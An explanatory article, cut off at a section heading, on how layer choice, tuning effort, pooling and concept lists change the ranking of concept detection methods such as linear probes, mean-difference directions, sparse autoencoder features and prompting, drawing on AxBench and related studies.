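# How layer choice, tuning effort and concept selection change the ranking of concept detection methods

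## What does a ranking of concept detection methods compare?

Concept detection is the task of deciding whether a text contains a named concept, such as a reference to rental equipment, a deceptive statement or a request on which lives depend. A detector can use the words alone, or it can use the internal state of a language model, the numbers that the model computes while it processes the text. Detectors that use internal state appeal to people who monitor AI systems because they cost little. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) notes that a classifier on these numbers can flag a property for a fraction of what a second, monitoring model costs. Researchers have proposed many such detectors, and they rank them by giving each one the same labelled texts and measuring how well its scores separate texts with the concept from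 texts without it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a token's vector by adding to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. A token's activation at a layer is its vector after that layer. A site is one model together with one layer at which researchers read activations.

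An activation reflects only its token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect whether the word means a pub or a rod, because the words that determine this come later. A concept may therefore show up at some tokens of a text and not at others, so a detector that scores tokens needs a rule for combining those scores into one score for the text. This step is called pooling, and the usual rules take the highest token score or the average.

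Most detectors that use activations also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers disagree about how far it holds, but it explains why the methods below look so alike.

### Four families of method

A reading vector is a direction in activation space, computed from contrasting examples, along which a researcher scores a concept. The simplest is the mean-difference direction:

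w = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

The score of a new activation h is the dot product h · w, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if activations have only two numbers, and the positives average (3, 1) and the negatives (1, 1), then w is the difference, (2, 0). A new activation (2, 5) scores 4 and (0.5, 5) scores 1. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both classes. The method has no training and almost nothing to adjust.

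Linear artificial tomography (LAT), described in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), finds a direction in a different way. It puts each text into a template that ends with a prompt about how much of the concept the text contains, and records the activation at the last token. It then subtracts activations in pairs and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. That direction is the reading vector, and the score is again a dot product. PCA needs no labels, and in their question-answering tests Zou and colleagues used labels only to choose the layer and the sign of the vector, which PCA leaves arbitrary. They report that pairing works better when the two texts are similar in everything except the concept.

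A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. It also takes a dot product h · w, but an optimiser finds w. The probe converts the dot product into a probability, p = sigmoid(h · w), where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w to minimise the cross-entropy −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. This requires hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

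Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two parts:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)  (encoder)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec  (decoder)

The list z has far more entries than h. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while penalising the number of non-zero entries in z, so only a few features are active at once. To detect a concept, a researcher picks one entry of z and uses its value as the score. Training doesn't assign meanings to the entries, so someone has to work out afterwards which feature matches which concept. Usually a language model writes a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most.

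In a prompting baseline, the researcher asks a language model whether the concept is present and uses the answer or rating as the score. This method needs no activations, so there is no layer to choose or direction to compute, but the researcher still has to choose the model and the wording of the question.

The mean difference, LAT, the probe and the dictionary feature score a text in nearly the same way, by comparing its activations with one stored vector. A ranking of these four therefore compares ways of obtaining that vector. Prompting, when it is included in the ranking, is a different kind of method because it doesn't use a stored vector.

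### Counting pairs: the AUROC

Rankings of detectors mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, a detector might score three texts with the concept at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four texts without it at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive at 0.9 scores above all four negatives, and the other two positives each score above three. That is 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

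Bajwa and Poesio chose a measure that depends only on the order of the scores, because accuracy requires a threshold above which the concept counts as present. No single threshold suits both a probe, whose scores centre on zero, and a mean-difference direction, whose raw scores do not.

Two properties of AUROC matter when methods score close together. Ties count as half a win, which affects detectors that return few distinct values. For example, a dictionary feature that is active on half of the positive texts and exactly zero on all other texts produces no false positives, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the inactive half of the positives ties with every negative. The scale is also compressed near the top. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) converts AUROC to a measure of separation, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. On that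 scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.98 is more than four times as large as the step from 0.70 to 0.73.

### Training, validation and test data

A sound comparison uses separate labelled texts for training, validation and testing. Researchers use the training texts to compute the detector, such as the averages behind a mean difference or the weights of a probe. They use the validation texts to make choices, such as which learning rate, feature or layer to use. They should use the test texts only to compute the final score.

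Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compares probes on SAE features with ordinary probes over 113 classification datasets. For each method, they kept the settings with the highest validation AUROC and then scored the resulting probe on separate test texts. They explain that if they had built probes from a large set of SAEs and reported whichever did best on the test data, SAEs could have appeared to beat the baselines merely through selection bias. This bias makes a score too high when the same data are used to choose the winner and to measure it. It grows with the number of candidates, so it favours the method with the most variants to try.

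### AxBench, a ranking with numbers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve detection methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models with roughly two and nine billion parameters. Wu and colleagues read activations at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger. Each of these four sites has its own 500 concepts, drawn from published descriptions of SAE features. A typical description is "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

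Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positives by answering an ordinary instruction while working the concept into the answer. The ordinary negatives, which all concepts share, are answers by the Gemma model under study to instructions with no concept attached. Only the test data contain hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in another sense. For a concept about the data format JSON, a hard negative might be code that manipulates data structures but never refers to JSON. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reused ten of the concepts and gives the exact test mix for each as 36 positives, 36 random negatives and 2 to 8 hard negatives.

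With 36 positives and about 40 negatives, the AUROC for one concept is computed from about 1,440 positive-negative pairs. If one positive text drops from above all the negatives to the middle of them, it loses 20 of those pairs, which lowers the concept's AUROC by 0.014.

Two methods in the table below fall outside the four families. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model's output towards it. The bag-of-words baseline fits a logistic regression to the word counts of texts, without using the model's activations.

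| Method | Source of the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | mean-difference direction | 0.942 |
| Probe | linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini rates the concept's presence from 0 to 2 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | SAE feature with the best AUROC on the training texts | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | word counts | 0.914 |
| LAT | first principal component of activation differences | 0.712 |
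| SAE | SAE feature whose description defines the concept | 0.695 |

SAE-A and the plain SAE use the same dictionaries and differ only in how Wu and colleagues picked the feature. That choice changes the score by 0.222, far more than the gap between any two of the top six methods. Wu and colleagues tested LAT without its question template and paired token activations at random, so many pairs differ in everything except the concept. The largest direction of variation among these pairs may have little to do with the concept, so LAT's score of 0.712 is weak evidence about how it performs with carefully matched pairs.

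The bag-of-words baseline scores only 0.028 below the winner, so vocabulary alone is enough to rank most of these test pairs correctly. This may be partly because one model wrote the positives and another wrote the ordinary negatives. Wu and colleagues say that the baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models.

It is also unclear how they score a text. They define the score as the maximum over the text's tokens when describing the task, but as the mean when presenting the results. These rules can rank texts quite differently when a concept appears in only one phrase of a long answer.

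### What could reorder the table

These averages depend on three sets of choices. The first is the layer; Wu and colleagues used two per model, the same two for every method that reads activations. This choice doesn't affect the prompt or the bag of words. The second is tuning, meaning how many settings they tried for each method, on which data and with how much human work. They tuned each trained method separately. The third is the list of concepts they averaged over.

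The scores of DiffMean, the probe, ReFT-r1 and the prompt are within 0.013 of one another. A paired t-test found no significant difference among DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1. DiffMean (roughly 2.22) and the prompt (2.08) are still close on the d′ scale, which spreads out scores near the top of the range. The plain SAE is far below them at 0.72.

Random errors, such as one misplaced text, largely cancel out over 2,000 concept scores (500 at each of four sites), but a choice that shifts many scores in the same direction does not. DiffMean would lose its average lead of 0.013 over the prompt if its score fell by 0.052 at one site and stayed the same at the others, and scores at individual sites do vary by that much. The two methods would also tie if 52 of the 2,000 concepts were replaced with ones on which DiffMean drops from a perfect score to guessing while the prompt's scores stay the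 same.

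## How does the layer change which method wins?

The AxBench averages combine four sites, and the methods rank differently at each one. The table below gives the mean AUROC at each site for the seven methods with the highest overall averages. "2B" and "9B" are the two Gemma models. Of the seven methods, only the supervised steering vector (SSV) is new. Wu and colleagues train this vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes the positive texts more probable. They use it as a detector by taking its dot product with each activation and replacing negative results with zero.

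| Site | DiffMean | Probe | ReFT-r1 | Prompt | SAE-A | Bag of words | SSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.948 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.934 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.965 | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.955 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.943 | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.854 |
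| Average | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.912 |

ReFT-r1 comes first at three of the four sites but sixth at layer 31 of the 9B model, where it scores 0.869, compared with 0.943 for the prompt and 0.942 for the probe. It beats DiffMean by 0.004, 0.019 and 0.011 at the other three sites but loses to it by 0.052 at layer 31, which is more than the three gains combined. DiffMean has the highest average across all four sites, although it doesn't come first at any of them. Without layer 31, ReFT-r1 would average 0.961 and DiffMean 0.950.

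A study with less computing time might have tested only one layer of each model, and there are four ways to choose that pair of layers. ReFT-r1 has the highest average in both pairs that include layer 20 of the 9B model, and the probe has the highest average in both pairs that include layer 31, so DiffMean never ranks first.

The order also depends on how the four AUROCs are averaged. Converting each site's AUROC to d′ before averaging puts ReFT-r1 ahead of DiffMean, 2.27 to 2.24, because the same gain in AUROC raises d′ more near the top of the scale.

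The scores of lower-ranked methods vary more across sites. LAT scores 0.742 and 0.809 at the two 2B sites, then 0.572 and 0.725 at the two 9B sites. The plain SAE scores 0.735, 0.755, 0.631 and 0.659 at the same four sites, so LAT beats it at every site except layer 20 of the 9B model. DiffMean has its best score, 0.955, at that site, so the activations there clearly carry information about the concepts, but LAT, which finds its direction without labels, mostly fails to capture it.

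### The concepts change along with the layer

Each site has its own 500 concepts, so when the layer changes, the concepts and the texts written about them change too. A column of the table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth on a method.

Two of the seven methods, the prompt and the bag of words, don't depend on the layer, so any change in their scores between two layers of one model must come from the concepts and the texts.

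| Method | Reads activations | 2B, layer 10 to 20 | 9B, layer 20 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | no | +0.011 | +0.003 |
| Bag of words | no | +0.022 | +0.008 |
| Probe | yes | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| DiffMean | yes | −0.002 | −0.034 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | +0.013 | −0.097 |
| SSV | yes | +0.016 | −0.056 |
| SAE-A | yes | −0.013 | −0.017 |

On the 2B model, the bag-of-words score changes more between layers than the score of any method that reads activations. A layer effect there would have to exceed about 0.02 to be visible in the table, and none does. On the 9B model, the two control methods change by less than 0.01, so smaller effects might be visible. ReFT-r1, SSV and DiffMean fall there by more than either control changes on either model, but SAE-A's fall is no larger than the largest control change.

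Subtracting the controls' movement from the other rows wouldn't remove the problem. The prompt and the bag of words move by different amounts, so there is no single figure to subtract. A list of concepts can also be harder for one method but not another. For example, a list with many concepts that depend on a particular word is easy for the bag of words, but not necessarily for a prompt.

Even if the lists are equally hard, a method's average AUROC can differ between them by chance. If its AUROC varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between its averages on two separate lists of 500 concepts has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/500), or about 0.006. Chance could therefore easily produce differences of up to about 0.012. Testing the same 500 concepts at both layers would remove the difference in difficulty and make the comparison much more precise. If each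 concept's change between layers had a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.001.

Relative depth doesn't explain the pattern either. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) are both about three quarters of the way through their models, but ReFT-r1 ranks first at one and sixth at the other. The two sites differ in model, concepts and ordinary negatives.

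Still, ReFT-r1's score drops too far at layer 31 for the lists alone to explain it. The probe and ReFT-r1 both score a token with a dot product on the same activations, and the probe reaches 0.942. A good direction therefore exists at layer 31, but ReFT-r1's training doesn't find it.

ReFT-r1 and SSV may fall furthest because both learn from a steering objective, which rewards vectors for changing what the model writes. A vector added at layer 31 has only about ten layers left in which to affect the output, so this objective may give a weaker signal about the concept. The steering results are partly consistent with this. On Wu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 2, the steering score of ReFT-r1 falls from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, while prompting, which has no layer, stays at 1.07. But on the 2B model, the steering score of ReFT-r1 also falls between its two layers, from 0.633 to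 0.509, while its detection score rises. Weaker steering is therefore not enough to explain worse detection. Training settings that suited the other three sites better could also be responsible.

### Why depth affects methods differently

Changing the layer can help one method and hurt another, because they use different properties of the activations. The mean difference uses only the distance between the class averages. Other methods also account for how widely the examples scatter around those averages, and a change of layer can alter the scatter without moving the averages.

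In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker study this with a family of directions. They write Δμ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction around their class average. The family is

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. They also scale each direction to length one, which doesn't affect the AUROC. When λ is very large, the λI term swamps Σ and the direction becomes the mean difference. When λ is close to zero and Σ has an inverse, the direction becomes Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is the Fisher discriminant. The Fisher discriminant gives less weight to directions in which the examples of a class scatter widely and more weight to directions in which they lie close together.

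A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) and that both classes have the same covariance. For a direction w, take the score of a random positive and subtract the score of a random negative. This difference is also Gaussian, with mean w · Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

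AUROC = Φ( w · Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

Now suppose each activation has two numbers and Δμ is (2, 1) at two imaginary layers, A and B. At layer A, the covariance is the identity matrix, so both numbers have variance 1 and the Fisher discriminant is the same as the mean difference. For w = (2, 1), the difference in score between a positive and a negative example has mean 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and variance 2 × 5 = 10. The AUROC is Φ(5/√10) = Φ(1.58), or about 0.94.

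At layer B, the first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 0.25, while the class averages are as far apart as before. For the mean difference, w · Δμ is still 5, but wᵀΣw is now 4 × 9 + 1 × 0.25 = 36.25, so the AUROC drops to Φ(5/√72.5) = Φ(0.59), or about 0.72. The mean difference gives most of its weight to the first number because the averages are furthest apart there, but that number is mostly noise. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of Δμ by the variance of the corresponding number, which gives (2/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.22, 4). Both w · Δμ and wᵀΣw are then 4.44, so the AUROC is Φ(4.44/√8.89) = Φ(1.49), or about 0.93.

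A prompt that scored 0.90 on these texts would rank last of the three methods at layer A but comfortably beat the mean difference at layer B. Its score would be the same in both comparisons, so its rank would depend on the choice of layer.

LAT would react even more strongly than the mean difference, because the variation between randomly paired activations includes both the distance between the classes and the scatter within them. At layer A, the largest variation lies along (2, 1), so LAT would find the best direction without any labels and score 0.94. At layer B, the largest variation lies almost entirely along the noisy first number, and LAT would score about 0.69. This may explain why LAT has its worst score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where DiffMean has its best.

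The gap between the two ends of the family is large in real models too. Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. For two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, the best direction in the family has an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, while the mean difference from the same activations has 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma-3-12B the mean difference scores 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing.

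These figures seem to conflict with AxBench, where DiffMean scores above 0.92 on two other Gemma models, but the experiments differ in several ways. Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token of each text, and their texts are existing answers and reviews. AxBench computes the class averages from every token, and its positive texts come from a different model than its ordinary negatives, which could push the averages apart in many directions at once. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

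A trained probe isn't the same as the Fisher discriminant, either. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches the discriminant as the amount of data grows. With fewer examples than dimensions, it can find another direction that separates the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to directions they compute with the formula.

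### The cost of estimating the scatter

The discriminant in the example above used the true covariance. A researcher has to estimate the covariance from labelled texts, and a good estimate takes many of them. With 4,000 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix has about 8 million distinct entries to estimate, compared with 4,000 for the mean difference.

Suppose a researcher works at layer A, where the true variances are both 1, but has only a handful of examples and estimates a variance of 2 for the first number and 0.1 for the second. The estimated discriminant is then (2/2, 1/0.1), or (1, 10), which relies almost entirely on the second number. Its true AUROC is 0.80, well below the 0.94 of the mean difference.

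Setting λ above zero limits this damage. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per number. Setting λ = τ gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and a covariance that is equal in all directions. The table gives the AUROC of three members of the family in the example.

| Case | Mean difference | λ = τ | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, covariance known | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
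| Layer B, covariance known | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Layer A, covariance badly estimated | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The best choice of λ depends on how uneven the scatter is at a layer and how accurately it can be estimated from the available data. With few examples, the mean difference can beat a more elaborate method even at a layer where the scatter is somewhat uneven, because it has fewer quantities to estimate. With thousands of examples, the discriminant may do better at the same layer.

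The real experiments have too little data to determine the covariance fully. Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews and the truthfulness directions from 2,944 answers. A set of 1,000 reviews in two classes can vary around its class averages in at most 998 independent directions out of several thousand. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is exactly zero.

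As λ approaches zero, the formula then produces only the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where the training texts show no scatter within either class, which is not the Fisher discriminant. Along this direction, all positive training texts get the same score and all negative ones get the same lower score. The training AUROC would therefore be perfect even if the concept's real signal were weak, and the separation might not hold on new texts. In all three models, the members of the family that do best on held-out texts have λ between τ and 3τ, well away from either end.

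The useful absolute value of λ also doesn't carry over between models, because the average variance τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty that is strong in LLaMA would have almost no effect in Gemma-3-12B.

AxBench has 144 training texts per concept, far fewer than these experiments use. On AxBench, DiffMean beats the trained probe at two sites, ties with it at one and loses at layer 31 of the 9B model. That pattern fits a trade-off between a simple estimate and an uncertain one, but the AxBench probe was also trained with different settings, so the small amount of data is only one possible explanation.

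### A sweep over ten depths

Sadeghi and Becker also tested how much the layer matters for a fixed set of concepts. Before running the experiments, they chose a layer at about 0.44 of each model's depth (layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen, layer 21 of 48 in Gemma). They then repeated the measurements at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the model. At each depth they computed six members of the family, from λ = 0.001τ to the mean difference, and recorded the best AUROC on held-out texts.

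The sweep includes a third concept, called "unknown". The model gave six answers to each of 4,000 short factual questions, and the detector had to predict from the last token of the question whether none of the six would be correct. The table gives the average over the three concepts at seven of the ten depths.

| Depth | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.767 |
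| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| 0.375 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| 0.4375 (chosen in advance) | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 0.75 | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| 0.875 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.944 |

The layer chosen in advance scores within 0.004 of the best layer in every model. From three eighths of the depth on, no concept's score varies by more than 0.04 between layers in any model. Earlier layers are much worse. The "unknown" concept in Gemma scores 0.650 at the earliest depth and 0.937 at its best, so a researcher who read a very early layer would conclude that the model barely encodes it.

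The best direction at each layer came from the same held-out texts used to score it, which slightly inflates every layer's score. Sadeghi and Becker checked this by choosing the direction on one half of the held-out texts and scoring it on the other. The layer chosen in advance then scored within 0.006 of the best layer for every model and concept. They didn't hold out the choice of the best layer, so selection bias still inflates its score. Choosing the layer in advance therefore probably lowers the score by slightly less than these gaps.

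They also report that the 95% intervals for the chosen layer and the best layer overlap in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both layers score the same texts, and comparing them text by text can detect much smaller differences. For truthfulness at layer 14 of LLaMA, for example, the 95% interval around the best direction's AUROC is 0.016 wide, but a paired comparison at that layer separates two directions whose scores differ by only 0.0065 (standard error 0.0023). The intervals for truthfulness are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat about seven answers to the same question as independent.

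A variation of 0.04 matters little to a researcher who wants to know whether a model encodes a concept, but it can matter when ranking methods. The four best methods in AxBench lie within 0.013 of one another. Between the chosen layer and the deepest one, the average in the sweep falls by 0.011 in LLaMA, 0.009 in Qwen and 0.016 in Gemma. A prompt's score doesn't fall when the layer gets deeper, so a shift of this size could be enough to change its place in a close ranking.

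Within the family, however, the order hardly changes with layer. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker identified all the directions whose AUROC was within one standard error of the best at each layer. The mean difference was not among these directions in any of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, and the best values of λ stayed between 0.1τ and 10τ. So with at least 1,000 labelled texts, adjusting for the scatter was better than using the mean difference at every layer.

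This result covers closely related methods that differ only in λ. Sadeghi and Becker didn't include prompts, dictionary features or directions trained like ReFT-r1 in the sweep, and ReFT-r1 moved most in AxBench. Their three concepts are also broad properties of a text or question, whereas AxBench has hundreds of narrow ones. A narrow concept might be easiest to detect at a different depth.

Token position had a larger effect than the choice among the later layers. When Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction at the last token and scored each text by its highest token score, the AUROC fell by 0.043 to 0.101. When they averaged the activations over the text and recomputed the direction from those averages, the AUROC changed by between −0.016 and +0.015. The large loss may come from applying a last-token direction to other tokens. Two studies that use the same layer of the same model can therefore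 get different results because they pool tokens differently.

Steering depends on the layer much more than detection does. In LLaMA, the mean difference has its largest effect on truthfulness at layer 10 and almost none at layer 28, where the best detector still scores 0.937. The ranking of steering directions also changes with depth. An intermediate member of the family has 0.99 times the mean difference's effect on truthfulness at layer 14 and 1.57 times its effect at layer 18. The ratio is higher at layer 18 partly because the mean difference's own effect there is about a third of what it is at layer 14.

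### Dictionary features are tied to the layers that have dictionaries

Moving a mean difference to another layer requires little more than computing two new averages, and moving a probe requires a short training run on the same labelled texts. A dictionary feature requires a dictionary trained on that layer's activations. If none exists, the researcher has to train one or leave the method out.

Wu and colleagues preferred models with published dictionaries and read layers for which these dictionaries existed. The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 could have used any layer, but they were compared only at those. The sweep by Sadeghi and Becker gives a rough idea of how much this could lower these methods' scores. In Gemma-3-12B, the best direction at three quarters of the depth scores 0.009 to 0.018 lower than at the best layer, depending on the concept. The later layer read in each AxBench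 model is at about that depth, though the models and concepts are different.

The dictionaries for the two AxBench models aren't equivalent either. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the base model, which has no instruction training, because none existed for the instruction-tuned model they were testing. For the 9B model, they used dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned version, and the feature lists came from larger dictionaries. A difference in SAE scores between the models could therefore come from the dictionary, the model or the layer.

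Comparisons between sparse autoencoders have the same limitation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and an average of 20 to 1,000 active features, and compared them on eight measures. They used only one middle layer per model, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Repeating the whole set at ten layers of each model would take more than 2,000 training runs.

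Sparse probing, one of the measures Karvonen and colleagues use, is close to concept detection. For each labelled concept, it selects the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative texts and trains a classifier on that feature alone. Matryoshka dictionaries, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on this measure among the types they trained on Gemma-2-2B. This result is from layer 12 and isn't evidence about which type would do best at layer 20, where AxBench tests the same model.

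Dictionaries can also detect concepts poorly because of feature absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as a general concept's feature failing to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. If the feature were exactly zero on the missed words and on every negative, its AUROC would be 0.975, because ties count as half. Karvonen and colleagues extended an existing measure of absorption so that it can be computed at any layer. A sweep that measured both absorption and detection for the same concepts at every layer could separate changes in the dictionary from changes in what the model encodes.

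## How can a layer be chosen without favouring a method?

Every method that reads activations needs a layer, and the way a researcher chooses it can distort a ranking in two ways. Choosing the layer on the test texts makes the reported score too high. Using one method's results to choose the layer for all methods may leave the others with a layer that doesn't suit them. Choosing the layer on held-out data prevents the inflated score, but the ranking can still favour the method whose results were used.

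### How much luck is in the best of 26 layers

Suppose that a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85 at every one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. A researcher scores each layer on 36 positive and 36 negative test texts, roughly the numbers in AxBench, and reports the best layer. The measured score at any one layer differs from 0.85 by chance, and a common approximation gives the standard error:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

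Here A is the true AUROC, and m and n are the numbers of positive and negative texts. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. With A = 0.85 and m = n = 36, the standard error is about 0.046.

The highest of 26 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.98 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring layer's AUROC would therefore be about 1.98 × 0.046, or 0.09, too high. The researcher would report an AUROC of about 0.94 for a detector that achieves 0.85, even though all layers are equally good.

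In a real model, the errors of different layers are correlated, because each layer only adds to the vector from the layer before and all layers score the same texts. A positive text that scores unusually low at layer 12 probably also does so at layer 13. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected inflation shrinks to 1.98 × 0.046 × √(1 − ρ), because the part of the error that all layers share doesn't affect which layer scores highest.

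| Correlation between layers' errors | Inflation of the best layer's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.029 |
| 0.98 | 0.013 |

Even at a correlation of 0.98, the inflation is 0.013, which equals the gap between the best and fourth-best methods in AxBench. Wu and colleagues fixed their layers beforehand, so their table doesn't contain this error, but repeating their comparison with a layer search on the test texts would introduce it.

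The size of the error depends on how many scores the researcher averages before choosing a layer. If one layer is used for all 500 concepts, chance errors on different concepts mostly cancel. The standard error of the average is 0.046/√500, or about 0.002, so picking the best of 26 layers inflates the score by at most about 0.004. This assumes that the errors on different concepts are independent. Shared negative texts, which AxBench uses, could make the inflation somewhat larger. Inflation is serious when the researcher chooses a separate layer for each concept, because each choice then rests on only 72 texts.

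A prompting baseline has no layer to search, so it gains nothing from a search over layers. Suppose that a prompt has a true AUROC of 0.87 and a mean-difference direction has 0.85 at every layer. If the researcher picks the best layer for each concept on the test texts and the correlation is 0.9, the direction will average about 0.88 and score higher than the prompt. Activation methods may also gain by different amounts. Dictionary features at two neighbouring layers usually come from separately trained dictionaries, so their errors may be less alike than those of two mean differences, and a search would then inflate their scores more.

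*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of using test data to choose where to probe models of brain recordings. It tested pretrained and randomly initialised versions of six models on three benchmarks, for 36 combinations, and probed each at several stages. Choosing the stage on validation data instead of test data lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine combinations, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output.

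Scores drop after re-selection partly because they are no longer inflated by luck and partly because validation sometimes picks a poor stage. In one combination, the intermediate stage's lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139 because validation had picked a stage that was much worse on the test data. In 11 combinations, an intermediate stage still led after re-selection.

### The layer as a hyperparameter

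Choosing a layer is a special case of choosing a hyperparameter. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that choosing hyperparameters can lead to overfitting, just as training a model can. The remedy is to choose the hyperparameters again for each test split, an approach they trace to work by Stone in 1974.

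Their clearest experiment compares two protocols for a classifier with only two hyperparameters, on 13 benchmark datasets. In the "external" protocol, they chose the settings once using all the data, then estimated the error rate by splitting the same data into ten parts and testing on each. In the "internal" protocol, they chose the settings separately for each test part, using only the other nine. The external protocol gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On the thyroid disease dataset, for example, it gave 3.74% instead of 4.28%. Cawley and Talbot note that such differences are often as large as those between competing classifiers.

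The bias can also change a ranking, because it doesn't help all methods equally. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers under a sound protocol and found almost identical average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then re-scored only one classifier with a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five data splits and reuses the median settings for all of them. Its average rank improved to 1.23, and the other two worsened to 2.38. The difference was now significant under a standard test, although the classifier itself had not improved. A layer search on test texts creates the same problem when it raises the probes' scores but not the prompt's.

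Giving every method the same shortcut didn't fix the problem, because on five of the 13 datasets it helped one classifier significantly more than another. In a further test, it hid the poor performance of a classifier whose tuning relied on very noisy scores. Cawley and Talbot conclude that researchers should compare each method together with its rule for choosing settings. For concept detection, the method being compared is then a linear probe whose layer is chosen by cross-validation, rather than a linear probe alone.

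### Ways to choose, and their cost

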